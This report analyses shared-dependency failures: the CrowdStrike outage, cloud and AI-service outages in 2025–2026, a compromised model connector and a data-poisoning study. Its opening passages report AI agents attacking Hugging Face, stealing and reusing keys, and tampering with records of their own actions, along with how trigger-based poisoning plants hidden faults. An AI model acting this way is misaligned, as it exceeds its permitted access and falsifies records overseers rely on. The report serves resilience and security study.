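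The independent investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search them. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had described other agents' behaviour too favourably. Using a model to investigate an attack it took part in weakens the check, for the same reason that a developer should be wary of letting a model mark its own work.

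Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic grader, and the investigators could still reconstruct the attack. More skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. If an attack destroyed or falsified the records, engineers might not know which machines to trust and would have to rebuild far more of them.

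The only irreversible loss that these accounts establish is the loss of secrecy. Hugging Face can replace a password, but it can't make copied data private again. The company found no sign that agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site. Other organisations download those models and build on them, so tampering could have caused faults at thousands of organisations.

### Hidden faults in training data

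An attacker can also put a fault into a model before anyone uses it, through data poisoning. Developers train models on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, and every copy has the same hidden fault.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned training documents an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the text, the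 largest models would have needed more than 5,000. The attack was unreliable with only 100 documents.

A developer therefore can't rely on a large volume of ordinary text to dilute poisoned documents. But the experiment's largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and gibberish is an easy fault to teach and to notice. Teaching a model to write insecure software for one customer could take many more documents. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might remove the fault.

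This experiment suggests a weakness in the kind of repair that worked for GPT-4o. OpenAI could go back to the previous version because that version didn't have the fault. If a developer had trained several successive versions on data containing poisoned text, all of them might have the resulting fault, and the developer might have to train a new model, which could take months. In the meantime, customers would need a model from another company that had not collected the same documents.

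Central control would still let the developer withdraw the model for everyone as soon as it knew about the fault. But the fault could be very hard to find, because the attacker chooses what triggers it and ordinary tests are unlikely to include that trigger. Using a second provider also gives only partial protection against attacks, since some that work on one company's model also work on others.

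### A compromised connector

Attackers can reach the users of many different models without compromising any of the models. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that lets a firm's applications call several companies' models through one connection. A firm that pays three model providers may pass every request through one such program, even if it thinks it has three independent suppliers.

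An attack of this kind leaves plenty of outside help available, because the models keep running and a firm can connect to one directly. Repair should also remain possible, because the connector's publisher can withdraw the tampered version and issue a clean one, which protects everyone who has not yet installed the bad version. Central control speeds up this part of the repair.

Each firm that installed the tampered version has to find and remove it from its own machines, which the publisher can't do. A connector needs access to the passwords for every model it calls, and an attacker may have copied them, so the firm also has to replace them all. If it only installs the clean version, the attacker may still have working passwords.

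The Hugging Face incident shows how a leftover key can undo a repair. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a key that the earlier agents had stolen and stored. OpenAI reports that these agents, which had taken no part in the theft, used the key to regain administrator access to the software store.

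## Case report: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. The outage is an obvious comparison for a fault in a widely shared AI model, because one trusted supplier's mistake reached thousands of organisations at once. The faulty file had nothing to do with the AI models that CrowdStrike's product also contains.

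### How the file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls memory, disks and every other program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies want to run software there. A program in the kernel can monitor the whole machine and start before malicious software does, and even an intruder with administrator rights has trouble switching it off. But it can't fail and restart like an ordinary application, because its failure crashes Windows.

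CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the program and, between versions, by sending small files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the February 2024 version added a type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

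The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern with a specific condition in that field. Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values, treated the next data in memory as an address, and tried to read from it. Windows crashed because the address was invalid.

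Restarting a machine often didn't fix it, because Falcon loads early in startup and the faulty file was still on the disk. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* gives figures from the crash reports that some customers share with Microsoft. Crashes in Falcon's driver (the part that runs in the kernel) went from none the day before to more than 4 million on more than 2 million machines, or about two per machine.

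### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the new pattern type several times. Its developers ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. In March the pattern type passed a stress test, which used a pattern made to match any value. Four real patterns released in March and April then worked without trouble. Before each release, a program called the Content Validator also checked the file against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values.

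Microsoft's hardware laboratory had also tested the driver and signed it. But as SecurityWeek points out, content that CrowdStrike supplied from outside the driver caused the crash. The laboratory could test Falcon only with the pattern files that existed at the time.

CrowdStrike did not run the new patterns in Falcon before releasing them. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company relied on the March test, the validator and the earlier successes. Running the file on a single ordinary Windows computer would almost certainly have exposed the fault. More checks by the validator would have missed it, because the validator and the faulty pattern depended on the same wrong definition. Ghanem's formula describes the same weakness in AI code review.

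### Why it went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to pattern files, which went straight to every customer, so a hospital that had held back new versions could still receive the faulty file within minutes. CrowdStrike sent pattern files out faster because they are meant to catch attacks that are already under way.

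The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. It crashed only Windows machines that ran a recent version of Falcon and were online during that time. It was just after midnight on the US east coast, so many office computers there were probably off. The same mistake at noon in New York might have crashed many more computers.

### Scale and losses

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. That share greatly understates the danger because CrowdStrike sells to large organisations, many of which run critical services. According to Fortune (2024), it had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

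The most detailed loss estimate, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), covers only Fortune 500 companies and excludes Microsoft. It finds that the outage hit a quarter of them, including all six airlines and about three-quarters of the health and banking companies. Health companies lost $1.94 billion, banks $1.15 billion and airlines about $860 million. Manufacturers, the largest group by revenue, lost only $36 million. *You have been CrowdStruck* (Vrdoljak and Haberny, 2025), a talk by two security specialists at Deutsche Telekom, estimates the worldwide loss at more than $10 billion.

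These figures are rough. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it gains if companies think they are underinsured. It also published its estimate on 24 July, while Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights.

Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the losses. Parametrix put the insured share of the $5.4 billion at 10 to 20 per cent, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube thought this could be the largest insured loss from one event in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, but far smaller than the extreme cases that insurers model. A year later, people in the industry said in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* that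 the financial effect had been negligible.

Payouts were low partly because many customers recovered quickly. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, explains that policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many had repaired their systems by then. Parametrix also attributes the low payouts to low policy limits and the large amounts that companies had agreed to bear themselves, so the insured loss is a poor measure of the harm done.

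### Hospitals

On the morning of the outage, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported that some hospitals were barely affected, while others were delaying procedures or sending patients elsewhere. Some local emergency call centres were also down.

A year later, Tully, Rao and colleagues published the first detailed measurements in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). They had already built a system to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals by checking every few hours whether a hospital's computers answered over the internet. Of 2,232 American hospitals with usable data, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption right after the update.

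Of the 1,098 services that had stopped responding, the researchers classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans, reading patient records and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169, such as staff rotas, mattered to operations. More than half were either unimportant, like donation pages, or impossible to identify.

About 58 per cent of the disruptions ended within six hours, and about 8 per cent lasted more than two days. A separate check of the connections hospitals use to share patient records found a median downtime of 5.1 hours.

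This method can overcount or undercount the systems that the outage disrupted. It can overcount because a system that doesn't respond from outside may still work inside the hospital, and because some systems fail on ordinary days. About six record connections a day went down in the two weeks before the outage, compared with 128 on 19 July. It can undercount because the scans could easily miss services in the cloud or behind a firewall. Nearly all the hospitals used record software from one company, Epic, so the 34 per cent may not hold for other hospitals.

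Tully and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients. Staff who lose their computers fall back on paper, which other research links to more medical errors, so some patients may have suffered lasting harm. But two-thirds of the hospitals in the study showed no disruption, and most places probably had a working hospital within reach.

### Repairing 8.5 million machines

Withdrawing the faulty file protected every machine that had not yet received it, but a crashed machine could download the corrected version only if it kept running long enough to reach the network. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart crashed machines and connect them to the network by cable, because Wi-Fi takes longer to connect. If a machine crashed again, someone had to start it in a repair mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

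Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, and an encrypted machine may need a recovery key before anyone can repair it. CrowdStrike published instructions for finding these keys in half a dozen management systems, including Active Directory, which runs on a company's own Windows servers. If those servers had crashed too, staff had to restore them before they could look up the keys for other machines, unless the company kept a copy elsewhere. The outage could therefore disable one means of recovering from it, but CrowdStrike also published a way to recover machines without their keys.

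Vrdoljak and Haberny note that cloud machines often lack a repair mode. Engineers instead had to detach a crashed machine's disk, connect it to a working machine, delete the file and put the disk back, or else restore a copy from before 04:09. This was awkward, but nobody had to travel. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover.

To help with the recovery, Microsoft had over 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and released a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024). It also worked with Google and Amazon, its main cloud rivals. Criminals tried to exploit the confusion, and CrowdStrike warned of a fake recovery manual and a fake Falcon update, both of which installed data-stealing programs.

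| Date in July 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the file |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows machines with Falcon are online |
| 25 July | Delta's flights are back to normal |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows machines with Falcon are online |

The number of machines online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent was close to a full recovery. The earlier figure of 97 per cent overstates how many of the crashed machines had recovered, because CrowdStrike counted every Windows machine with Falcon, including those that never crashed. Falcon must have run on more than the 8.5 million machines that crashed, since machines that were off that night did not crash. Three per cent of 8.5 million is 255,000, so several hundred thousand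 machines may still have been down after five days. The recovery figures come only from CrowdStrike. The German government's cybersecurity agency tracked the recovery but quoted CrowdStrike's number (BSI, 2024).

BSI and the trade association Bitkom surveyed 311 German companies that the outage had hit directly or through their business partners, though BSI says the sample is not representative. Nearly half of the directly affected companies stopped work completely or in part, and they took ten hours on average to resume fully, according to Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024). Techzine reports that repairing everything took two days on average, and that 47 per cent were back to normal within a day while 8 per cent needed more than five days.

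Three-quarters of the companies solved the problem themselves, using staff they already employed, while CrowdStrike contacted only 9 per cent directly. The use of customers' own staff is probably the main reason the repair took days, when a central pool of a thousand technicians would have needed more than a year. On average, companies with at least 2,000 employees spent 1,394 working hours on the repair, and those with fewer than 20 employees spent 15.

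### Why Delta took longer

The outage hit several large US airlines on the same morning, but they recovered at very different speeds. On Monday 22 July, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30 per cent of its schedule, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200, according to Fortune (2024). Delta took until Thursday to return to normal, four days longer than most of its rivals, and cancelled more than 7,000 flights in all.

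Fortune (2024) reported during the disruption that Delta had told its employees over half of its computer systems ran on Windows. Staff had to repair each of these systems by hand and then get the applications to work together again. Bloomberg traces the delay to one internal system, which processes changes to flights and crews. There were so many changes to process at once that Delta could not match its crews to its planes. The common-mode failure then set off a cascade within the company, as each flight that failed to leave put more people in the wrong city.

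An airline can have such a cascade without any shared software fault. Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days after a winter storm in December 2022, while other airlines recovered in a couple of days, according to ABC News' *US is investigating Delta's flight cancellations*. In July 2024, Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike and had few cancellations. Variety among suppliers therefore kept some planes flying, but the length of the disruption at affected airlines depended heavily on their own systems. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta's response.

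Delta and nearly everyone else affected eventually recovered without outside rescue. More than 99 per cent of the world's Windows machines kept working, as did every Mac and Linux computer. Repairs were slow and in places awkward, but technicians could do them with ordinary tools. The outage was very widespread, but it did not prevent recovery, apart from any harm to patients, which nobody has measured.

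### How far the comparison with AI holds

The strongest similarity is the relationship with the supplier. Falcon's customers gave CrowdStrike deep access to their machines and let it change what ran there without asking first. Customers who let an AI provider's agents operate their systems accept much the same arrangement, because the provider can replace the model at any time. The testing also failed in a similar way. CrowdStrike checked its file against the definition that contained the mistake, and OpenAI judged the flattering version of GPT-4o partly by users' approval, which had helped cause the flattery.

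The comparison with shared AI models is weaker when it comes to repair. In IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet*, the computer engineer Doug Jacobson uses the outage to argue that dependence on a few suppliers is the real risk, but he describes it as an outage of thousands of websites. A company that runs websites on its own servers can usually restore them all from one place, as can the provider of a hosted AI model. CrowdStrike could not restore the affected computers this way, so the outage was harder to repair than a similar fault in a hosted model would be. It is a better guide to faults in AI that runs on customers' own devices.

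In other ways, the CrowdStrike fault was easy to deal with. Millions of computers showed blue screens within minutes, so the fault was obvious, and engineers could find the exact line where the program failed. Deleting one file fixed the problem. Falcon had read from the wrong part of memory but had not written to it, so repaired machines still had all their data except unsaved work. The developer of an AI model that gives bad advice may have none of these advantages.

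### A silent or a hostile version

If the file had made Falcon miss one kind of attack instead of crashing, every machine would have stayed online, and CrowdStrike's measure of recovery would have stayed at 100 per cent. Customers would have seen no sign of a problem until intruders found the gap. The repair would have been easy, since working machines can download a new file in minutes. But it would have come after the intruders' thefts, and each customer would then have had to search its own systems for intruders. Many AI faults probably resemble this case more than the July 2024 outage.

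An attacker could do more damage, depending on which part of the update system they controlled. CrowdStrike stresses that pattern files contain settings, not program code, and that an attacker could not have exploited the July bug. Someone who controlled only the pattern files could perhaps crash machines or stop Falcon from detecting certain attacks. To erase disks, they would probably have to insert their own code into a new version of Falcon, which CrowdStrike releases in stages. A patient attacker could get around the staged release with code that does nothing until a set date.

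Customers would then have to restore each machine from a backup, if the attacker had not reached the backups too, and refuse updates from the company that knew the software best. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on hospitals and the outage, reports that hospitals that have to fall back on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average. By comparison, the typical record connection in Tully and colleagues' study was down for about five hours, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. The closest real counterpart to such an attack is NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017, which Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike* mentions as the last event of similar importance to cyber insurers.

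### What has changed since

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests every new pattern and releases each one in stages, starting with a small group of machines and waiting for results before moving to a larger one. Customers can decide when and where to accept the files. Two outside companies began to review the code.

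Staged release is the most valuable of these changes because it limits the damage even from a fault that nobody has thought to test for. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staging also delays protection for the remaining machines, which matters when an attack is already spreading.

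The method relies on somebody noticing the fault in the first group. A crash is obvious, but a missed attack or a slightly worse medical judgement might not show up among 85,000 machines within an hour, or even a month. OpenAI's small trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not expose the model's fault.

By 2025, Microsoft required security companies joining the current version of its Microsoft Virus Initiative to commit to safer release practices and to testing how they would respond to an incident, according to CRN. Customers can do little to check whether a supplier keeps these commitments.

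Microsoft also plans to let security software do more of its work outside the kernel, as Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reported two months after the outage. This change would help recovery most, because if a security program fails outside the kernel, Windows can keep running and download the correction, although the machine has less protection in the meantime. The move is slow because running in the kernel helps security software counter attackers. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that "significant work remains" before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

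## Outage records: clouds and AI services in 2025 and 2026

CrowdStrike's customers needed days to repair their computers, whereas a cloud or AI provider can correct a fault in its own machines centrally. In two large cloud outages in late 2025, engineers corrected the original fault in about three hours, but one outage lasted nearly six hours and the other more than fourteen.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

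Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, services began to fail in AWS's northern Virginia region, a group of data centres that many companies depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the address records of DynamoDB, a database service.

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS adds and removes machines constantly, so it automates the updating of these addresses. A program called the Planner writes lists of current addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, each try to put the latest list into the directory. AWS runs three copies so that the work continues if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

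1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of these into the directory.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began a routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.
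5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another list, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

From 11:48 p.m., programs couldn't look up DynamoDB's addresses. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes, but some of their repair tools had also stopped working. A temporary fix restored those tools by 1:15 a.m., and all the addresses were back by 2:25 a.m.

Most of the outage was still to come. Computers already running on EC2, AWS's computer rental service, kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. The program that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, so the leases expired during the failure. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and each failed attempt went back into the queue.

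AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The backlog grew faster than the repairs, so waiting would not have cleared it. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers worked cautiously. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming requests and began restarting the management program, and by 5:28 a.m. it had renewed every lease.

Another backlog then delayed network connections for newly started computers by hours. AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among computers, tested some of these computers before they were connected and wrongly treated them as broken. Automatic failover then took more capacity out of service, until engineers turned it off at 9:36 a.m. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the outage, 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for the service to recover.

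In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, a note for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, Tauschek (2026) lists ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat among the services the outage disrupted.

AWS's other regions were mostly working, and customers with copies of their databases there could use them. But some customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours, because the support centre had switched to another region as planned, then received invalid account data and locked out legitimate users. Akamai, which competes with AWS, adds that some customers' written instructions for switching by hand relied on AWS controls that had stopped working.

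### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. Its outage on 18 November 2025 resembled CrowdStrike's, since it too began with a faulty file that the company sent everywhere at once. Cloudflare (2025) explains how this happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. An automatic query that had always returned one set of entries now returned duplicates as well.
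3. The query's results went into a file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics of web traffic, but it now listed more than 200.
4. Cloudflare's software had reserved memory for at most 200, and it crashed when it read the file.

Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it across its whole network because bots change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike had skipped staged release for much the same reason.

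For customers on an older version of the software, websites stayed up, but the model gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

*Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*, dbaplus Community's retelling of Cloudflare's account, lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among the services that failed. Both of that autumn's big outages therefore affected ChatGPT, although they began at different companies and had unrelated causes.

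Cloudflare's engineers took a long time to find the fault because it came and went. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file sent to the network every five minutes could be good or bad. The repeated recoveries looked like the effects of an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, failed at the same time by coincidence, leading some engineers to suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

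Cloudflare stopped sending new files at 14:24 and had a correct one in place by 14:30. Then a rush of customers trying to log in overloaded its control panel for almost an hour. Everything was working again at 17:06. Cloudflare's account gives the start as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another, while ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, gives it as about 11:30. The outage lasted about five hours and 40 minutes.

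During much of that time, most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach the control panel, because its login page used Cloudflare's own test for bots. The same fault could have locked out a customer who wanted to change settings to send visitors around Cloudflare.

Providers can also share a dependency without their customers knowing. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty update around the world within seconds, and many of its services failed for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services, including one that runs AI models, because they stored data with a supplier that failed in the same incident. Tauschek observes that a customer who bought from both companies did not have two independent providers.

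### Why recovery outlasts the repair

In several of OpenAI's outages in 2026, new problems followed a repair. On 23 July, a network maintenance failure at one of its suppliers disrupted traffic to and from a region, according to OpenAI (2026). Service recovered after three and a half hours. The supplier's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then disrupted the network again, perhaps because returning users looked like an attack. BTW Media reported that afternoon that OpenAI had not named the supplier.

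Two days later, engineers withdrew an incompatible configuration and restored service within an hour. But a bug in the release system let an automatic process reinstall the configuration, and the service failed again (OpenAI, 2026).

| Outage | First repair or recovery | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min (longer for some Redshift customers) |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 h | About 5 h 40 min |
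| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 3 h 32 min | 6 h 42 min |
| OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | 51 min | 2 h 59 min |

The first repair took just over half of the total time at Cloudflare and in OpenAI's outage of 23 July, less than a third in OpenAI's outage of 25 July, and less than a fifth at AWS. Backlogs, users returning at once and automatic safety systems accounted for much of the rest. A company that plans only for the time a supplier usually needs to find and fix a fault will therefore underestimate how long an outage lasts. All these recoveries succeeded, though, and AWS describes delays and backlogs rather than lost data.

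Other large outages in 2026 each affected only one provider. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports a major Claude outage on 2 June, and the Free Press Journal reports another on 24 August that lasted about three hours and 24 minutes. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren’t Pricing In* (2026) reports a worldwide failure of Microsoft's email service in November.

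### 3 September 2026

On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within 80 minutes of one another. The three services run different models and belong to rival companies, so many customers would have considered them backups for each other.

Published times for the outage conflict, partly because some reports give the moment when errors began and others give the moment when a company announced them. In UTC, which is seven hours ahead of Pacific time, the most plausible sequence is this:

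| Service | Errors began | Errors ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Between 15:17 and 16:55 |
| Gemini (unconfirmed) | About 14:45 | About 15:15 |

The start time of Claude's outage comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic posted its first notice three minutes later, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates. Grok's status page recorded an outage of about three and a half hours.

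The reported times for ChatGPT's outage are the hardest to reconcile. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says complaints began at about 7:30 a.m. Pacific time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated its routing error to 7:43 and the fix to 8:17. But OpenAI opened the incident on its status page at 7:58 and closed it at 9:55, and Xinhua describes a second period of errors. ChatGPT was therefore impaired for at least 34 minutes and at most two hours and 12 minutes. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 as the end, which matches none of OpenAI's times and is probably a mistake.

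Google acknowledged no general failure of Gemini, but OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, lists Gemini among the outages that the companies confirmed. Anyone who used such entries to count joint failures would count one provider too many in this case.

In the reports of that week, no company confirmed a common cause. OpenAI later published a write-up of its own incident.

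#### A shared data centre

The Claude and Grok failures quite likely shared a cause. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's failure on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is one such partner, having agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres, according to ITPro.

The timing fits, since errors on the two services began within about seven minutes of each other. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January. At that rate, the chance that one would begin within seven minutes of Grok's failure is less than one in a hundred. Claude users also received "Overloaded" errors, according to a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Suddenly losing a data centre would have left Anthropic with too little capacity. It could then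 have recovered before Memphis did by moving work to the computers it rents elsewhere.

Anthropic has not confirmed this. It described the cause only as an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside supplier. Claude also produces overload errors on ordinary days, and one Claude model had a separate 19-minute incident earlier that morning.

The Memphis outage doesn't readily explain ChatGPT's failure, which began over an hour later and which OpenAI attributed to routing. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no failure in Microsoft's records for the data region that some reports blamed and that all three companies supposedly use. ITPro found no reported downtime at AWS or Google Cloud, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally.

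#### Displaced users

Some people suggested that Claude's and Grok's users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Many could have switched immediately, since about half of the businesses that pay for AI on Ramp already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports a somewhat similar case from June 2024, when the AI search service Perplexity failed under a surge of requests while ChatGPT and Claude were down.

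The delay counts against this explanation. Software that switches providers automatically does so in seconds or minutes, and most people don't wait an hour before they open another chatbot. OpenAI can also overload its own systems without extra users. OpenAI said that a routing change on 14 July sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Displaced users may still have made the September failure worse, or led engineers to change the routing.

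The evidence for displacement is better for Gemini. Outside monitors recorded failures of its API from about 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly the half-hour of OpenAI's routing error. Claude and Grok had already been down for more than an hour without any visible effect on Gemini. Google reported trouble with newly created access keys, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, and a rush of new users would create many such keys. But a network fault that affected both companies would explain the timing equally well.

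#### Coincidence

An OpenAI incident soon after the Memphis outage would be only mildly surprising even if the two were unrelated. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's public list has 36 incidents for July and 19 for August, or about one every 27 hours. If they fell at random, one would begin in any given 90-minute period about one time in 18.

A large outage would be much more surprising. International Business Times reports that ChatGPT drew more complaints on 3 September than in any outage for over a year. If outages of that size happen once a year, the chance that one begins in a given 90 minutes is less than one in 5,000. But the number of complaints may overstate the outage's size, because people were already looking for news of AI failures that morning. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) classes the incident as minor.

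On this evidence, Claude and Grok probably failed together because of Memphis, and ChatGPT probably had a separate fault, which displaced users may have made worse. Customers lost service either way, but the cause affects how to prevent a repeat. If the cause was Memphis, Anthropic can reduce the risk by keeping more spare capacity elsewhere, but if it was displaced users, every provider needs spare capacity for its rivals' customers.

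### What complaint counts measure

Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking website Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI service received more than ten times its normal number of problem reports from American users. The combined total for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2.

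This is weak evidence that the services failed eight times as often. Ookla counts a bad day when reports exceed ten times the service's own median, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* explains, so 201 reports would make a bad day for a service that normally gets 20 a day but not for one that normally gets 2,000. Growth can distort the comparison further if the median covers the whole period from January 2025 to April 2026, because a service whose users multiplied would pass the threshold more easily at the end, even if each user had no more trouble than before. The number of Claude's business customers grew very quickly over that time.

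The number of reports also depends on who uses a service. On 3 September, reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States and those about Claude at about 1,400, although Claude was impaired for longer. When software calls a model automatically, its failed calls don't add to these counts.

Other measures can reverse Ookla's ranking, which gave Claude nearly twenty times as many bad days as ChatGPT in the quarter. Ripper (2026), in *I Tracked AI Service Outages for a Month. Here's What I Found*, checked the services' reported status every two minutes from 20 February to 20 March, within the same quarter. Claude's API was down for two hours and 14 minutes, and OpenAI's for five hours and 38 minutes. The author is anonymous, and the period is short.

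The companies' own figures have other problems. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) says Anthropic reported 99.05 per cent availability for Claude's programming interface in the 90 days to late April 2026, or about 20 hours lost. In early September, OpenAI reported 100 per cent availability for Codex over the previous 90 days, according to Notebookcheck, but its own incident record listed four parts of Codex as affected on 3 September. The February edition of IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) warns that a company with more recorded incidents may be reporting more openly.

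Ookla's series still suggests that more people noticed and reported failures in early 2026. It can't provide a value for β, the shared fraction of failures, because the totals don't show which services failed on the same days. With 39 bad days for Claude and 7 for Gemini in a 90-day quarter, about three would coincide by chance.

### Models withdrawn on purpose

A provider can also cause a common failure deliberately, by withdrawing a model or one of its functions while its computers still work. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 was suspended entirely, and OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models in September.

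Anthropic and OpenAI each report uptime for all their models combined, so the percentages may barely change when one model becomes unavailable. Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5 among the models with errors on 24 August and 3 September, so it was in service rather than suspended on both days. Those listings don't show how long the suspension lasted or how many customers it affected.

OpenAI's pause may not have interrupted service for any customer. A developer's most capable models may be used only by its staff, like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. If a similar pause covered a public model, the effect would vary greatly with how much each customer relied on tools, which let a model search the web, run code or change files. Without tools, a chatbot could still help someone draft a letter, but an agent that repairs software would have to stop.

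When a provider withdraws a model, more help is usually available than when a data centre fails. The provider can keep its other models running and give users notice, which they don't get before a power failure. If willing, the provider can also restore the model as quickly as it withdrew it.

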